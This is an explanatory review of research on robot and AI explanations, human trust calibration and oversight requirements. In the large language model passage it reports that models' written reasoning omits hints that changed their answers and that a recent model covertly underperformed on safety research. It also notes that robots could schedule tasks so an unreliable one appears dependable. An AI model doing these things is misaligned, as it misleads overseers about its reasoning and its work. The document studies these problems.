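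A direct test would be to make some of the drones unreliable without telling the players, then compare how often each group followed good and bad advice. If evidence-based reasons help players calibrate their trust, compliance should drop mainly for the bad advice. In the study as run, lower compliance tended to mean less treasure.

### Trust and the order of failures

A later study from the lab found that trust can shift without an explanation or a change in the robot's overall performance. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (2024), Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a Sawyer arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The robot succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Everyone saw the same videos, but one group saw the failures first, another in the middle and the third last.

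Participants rated the robot's competence after each video. The average ratings were similar whether they saw the robot's failures first, in the middle or last, at between 3.5 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale. After a short memory game, participants filled in a longer survey about the robot as a whole. Those who had seen the failures last gave it 2.59 for trust, compared with 3.68 from those who had seen them first and 3.65 from those who had seen them in the middle. The competence scores followed the same pattern.

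Luebbers and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give the latest events too much weight in memory. The competence scores support this explanation, because people who had just rated the videos at 3.61 on average gave the robot 2.18 on a nearly identical question when they looked back. The fall in trust is harder to call a mistake, because trust concerns what the robot will do next, and someone who has watched a machine succeed and then fail might reasonably suspect that it is breaking down.

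A questionnaire at the end of an experiment may partly reflect how the last few minutes went, which matters for measuring calibration. The sudoku and treasure-hunt studies both used such questionnaires, and in the sudoku study many of the players who were warned without being given a reason had just watched the robot halt their game. Luebbers and colleagues recommend asking at intervals and averaging the answers.

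They also propose using the bias. A robot could schedule its riskier jobs for the middle of a session, or keep working for a while after a failure so that people remember something better. If someone relied on it too much, it could schedule the tasks it was likely to fail for times when failures would be most noticeable. This might bring a person's overall trust closer to the robot's actual success rate, but the same scheduling could make an unreliable robot look dependable.

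Even when a robot uses the technique honestly, the person learns little about when to trust it. The arm in the videos delivered three table feet but failed to deliver a foot together with some nuts. A worker needs to know which jobs to check, but changing the order of the jobs can only make the worker more or less wary of all of them.

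## What other research shows

### Explanations that don't match the policy

Hayes and Shah accept that a robot's policy may be unreadable and add an explanation to it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects this approach for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and the user cannot know which cases those are.

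Rudin would instead train a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action). Rudin argues that these models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

The mismatches Terra and colleagues found when they tested the 2017 method support Rudin's first point. The second point is harder to apply to a robot that works from camera images, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader.

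Hayes and Shah point out that readable code can be slow to search. That is a reason to add a question-answering system to an interpretable policy, but not a reason to prefer an opaque policy. An engineer could check the system's answers against a readable policy line by line, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), of Tufts University, make a related objection about robots in particular. In *Explaining in Time*, they argue that a robot's explanation must accurately represent how it reached its decision, and that an approximation that makes an onlooker feel better informed is not enough. In their example, a robot drops something, either because it fumbled or because it wrongly believed that someone had told it to let go. The two cases look alike from outside but call for different repairs.

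They borrow an example from the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall. Similarly, a reader can learn from an accurate summary of logged behaviour that a robot drops bars near the loading door, but not whether the cause is the cold, the glare or a rule about doors.

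Arnold and colleagues also want robots to explain what they were trying to do and which social rules they were following. They cite Hayes and Shah as an example of explanation that supports joint work, and argue that robots in public places will need to do more. They propose a robot that bases its decisions on explicit principles and can then cite them.

The best reply on Hayes's behalf comes from their own paper, where they concede that people can predict a system's actions without knowing how it works internally, and that prediction may matter more for some coordinated tasks. A worker deciding where to stand, for example, mostly needs to know when the bar will fall. This defence holds as long as the situation resembles those in the log. If the warehouse gets new lights, a worker who knows only about the door has no reason to expect drops in new places, unlike one who knows that glare causes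 them.

Large language models complicate the question because they can write their own explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested these explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, but the experiment shows that plausible reasoning can omit what decided the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that a much more recent model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

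The 2017 method looks better in this comparison because it doesn't rely on explanations generated by the policy itself. An engineer can also count how often its descriptions overstate or understate the behaviour, but there is no check this simple for a model's explanation of its own reasons.

### Whether people rely on the right advice

Even a faithful explanation may not help people decide when to follow a machine. The broadest recent evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI help. But in data from 7,706 participants, they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations. A gain of that size would move a typical participant from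 the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

Studies with a low risk of bias showed a gain of 0.05, which was not significant, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Excluding the high-risk studies reduced the overall gain to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that listed important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the result.

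These figures measure accuracy, which can stay the same even when reliance changes. If an explanation makes people follow both good and bad advice more often, the two effects may roughly cancel. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people who saw them followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

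A larger experiment on skin cancer separates the two effects. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them and wrong about two. The help came in four forms, and the table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with each.

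| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap of the image regions that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the AI was usually right. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly more harm than the bare prediction. If the changes in the table held at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would produce a larger overall gain than bare predictions whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A designer who looked only at the average would therefore choose the form of help that made over-reliance worst. The treasure hunt in Hayes's lab could not have revealed this harm because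 its drones were competent.

Research from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington supports a similar conclusion. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that 228 experienced evaluators screened proposals for a social-impact competition. AI recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a written rationale made the evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve the results, and they wrongly rejected more good ideas.

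Expertise affects how people respond to an AI's advice. Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, and found that the doctors benefited from correct advice and largely resisted wrong advice. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The lead author suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the doctors' first answers were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their scores much.

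Explanations have a somewhat better record in reviews of medical research. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review also describes studies in which explaining a wrong recommendation made clinicians trust it less, which is what calibration requires. How a system presents its reasons may also matter. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments with 474 people in total and recommends partial explanations where over-reliance is especially dangerous.

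Supporters of Hayes could fairly object that most of this research studies one-off tasks, such as classifying a photograph, in which a mental model of the AI is less useful than it would be to a worker who shares a bench with the same robot for months. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations may help people learn which features of a task matter and when to rely on the machine. Haag's meta-analysis leaves out studies that gave explanations after a task to help with later ones, so its small average effect doesn't settle whether explanations help people learn in this way. When Hayes's lab compared descriptions with step-by-step plans, it found some evidence of such learning but no evidence that people made better choices.

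*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two older experiments that tested explanations during teamwork. In the game Minecraft, a person built a house while a software partner gathered materials. The partner followed small decision trees with four possible outcomes each, so its policy was very readable by Rudin's standard. Some displays showed the whole tree, and others showed a short phrase about what the partner was doing.

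In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions when it paused. Explanations made no significant difference to what they noticed about the current scene, but helped them answer harder questions about how the partner made decisions and what it would do next. The second experiment measured teamwork. Novices did better with explanations, though more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations, and Paleja and colleagues conclude that the attention the explanations required outweighed their benefit.

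This fits the doctors' results better than it first appears to. An expert can use prior knowledge to catch a machine's errors, but a machine that does its job well makes few errors, and reading its explanations still takes time. This also supports the decision by Hayes's lab to weigh each justification against a penalty for interrupting. That penalty is fixed, though, and these results suggest it should be higher for experts.

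People can also come to trust a robot for reasons unrelated to understanding it. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, paired 80 students with a robot dog in an outdoor search. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which was either good or bad at finding the targets. It followed some students around and danced when they succeeded, but kept its distance from others. Each student then solved nine visual puzzles after seeing the dog point to an answer for each. Five of the dog's answers were wrong.

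Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one. The first group did so more often than students whose dog had been incompetent and aloof, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). The researchers had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes.

The experiment included no explanations, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped. It does count against the claim that people must understand a machine before they trust it. It doesn't refute the claim that people are *justified* in trusting only what they understand, and misplaced trust in a friendly dog makes that claim somewhat more urgent. The result also suggests that future studies should include a robot that pays attention to its partner without explaining itself. A robot that stops to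 explain itself is also paying attention, so researchers who compared it only with a silent robot could mistake the effect of attention for the effect of the explanation.

### What people need to oversee a learned policy

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. These models make the 2017 approach harder to use, because a robot that accepts open-ended instructions may need a very large number of hand-written predicates.

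Researchers have begun to study how these models work internally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Bear Häon and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of internal activity linked to ideas such as speed and direction. Changing that activity while the robot was running also changed its movements, both in simulation and on a physical arm. This is evidence about causes, which Arnold and colleagues want and a behaviour log can't supply. But finding the part of a network that represents "slow" isn't enough to predict when the robot will let go of a bar. The method is for engineers, and a worker on the floor would still need someone to turn the findings into a warning.

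Simulation is another way to fill gaps in a log. If the log contains no people, an engineer can add a person to a simulated scene and see what the robot does.

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, automate this kind of inquiry for self-driving cars. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, a language model queries a driving simulator. It can have the simulator rerun the scene without another vehicle, or with a car kept in its lane. After several rounds, the model writes an answer, for example that the car moved over because another vehicle had cut in and slowed it down. If the car no longer changes lanes when that vehicle is removed, the explanation has causal support, at least inside the simulator.

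Gyevnár and colleagues tried the system with five language models on ten driving scenarios. It raised scores for perceived correctness by at least 7.7% with every model, and with four of them it improved predictions of the car's goal by 23%. However, another language model gave the scores and made the predictions, so the study doesn't show that the explanations would help a passenger or a safety driver. The cars were running conventional planning algorithms on a two-dimensional road. A vision-language-action model would need a simulator that produces convincing images.

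In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team (2025) tested robot policies on generated video of what the robot would see as it moved, and checked the results against more than 1,600 trials with real robots. The simulator predicted which versions of the policy would perform better, including in unfamiliar scenes, and exposed some unsafe behaviour. A reliable ranking helps a company choose between two versions, but it doesn't show how often either will fail, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to let it near people.

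Simulation is also limited in what it can show about rare failures. If a robot completes 100,000 simulated carries without dropping a bar, and those carries are a fair sample of the real job, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true drop rate is below about 3 in 100,000. In a warehouse that makes 10,000 carries a day, that could still mean a drop roughly every three days. A fair sample is also hard to get, because the simulation has to include people who get tired, take shortcuts and change their habits once they have a robot beside them.

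Simulation can therefore serve part of the purpose that Hayes and Moniz gave it. It can justify deploying a system that nobody fully understands, provided that real conditions stay close to the simulated ones and testing can establish that the failure rate is tolerable. But people on the floor still need a signal from the robot when real conditions differ too much from the simulated ones. This could be as simple as a light that comes on in unfamiliar situations.

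People also need a way to act on what they learn. For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and sorted them into six categories. Explanation belongs in two of these, keeping people informed and helping them decide. The others cover who controls what, protection from harm, monitoring the performance of humans and robots, and the basic capabilities and authority of each. A robot that enters a safe mode when it fails meets one of these requirements without explaining anything. Counting categories doesn't show which matter most, and an override is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. Still, the list suggests that engineers in safety-critical fields treat explanation as one safeguard among several.

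Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily.

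These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. How the law classifies a robot determines which date applies to it, if either does.

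The delay leaves time for research that the law will need. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* points out that current policy relies heavily on human oversight, while researchers can't yet say clearly what makes oversight effective. Article 14's requirements may conflict with each other. A company could add written explanations to help overseers interpret a system's output, but the skin-cancer experiment suggests that these could worsen automation bias in people without expertise.
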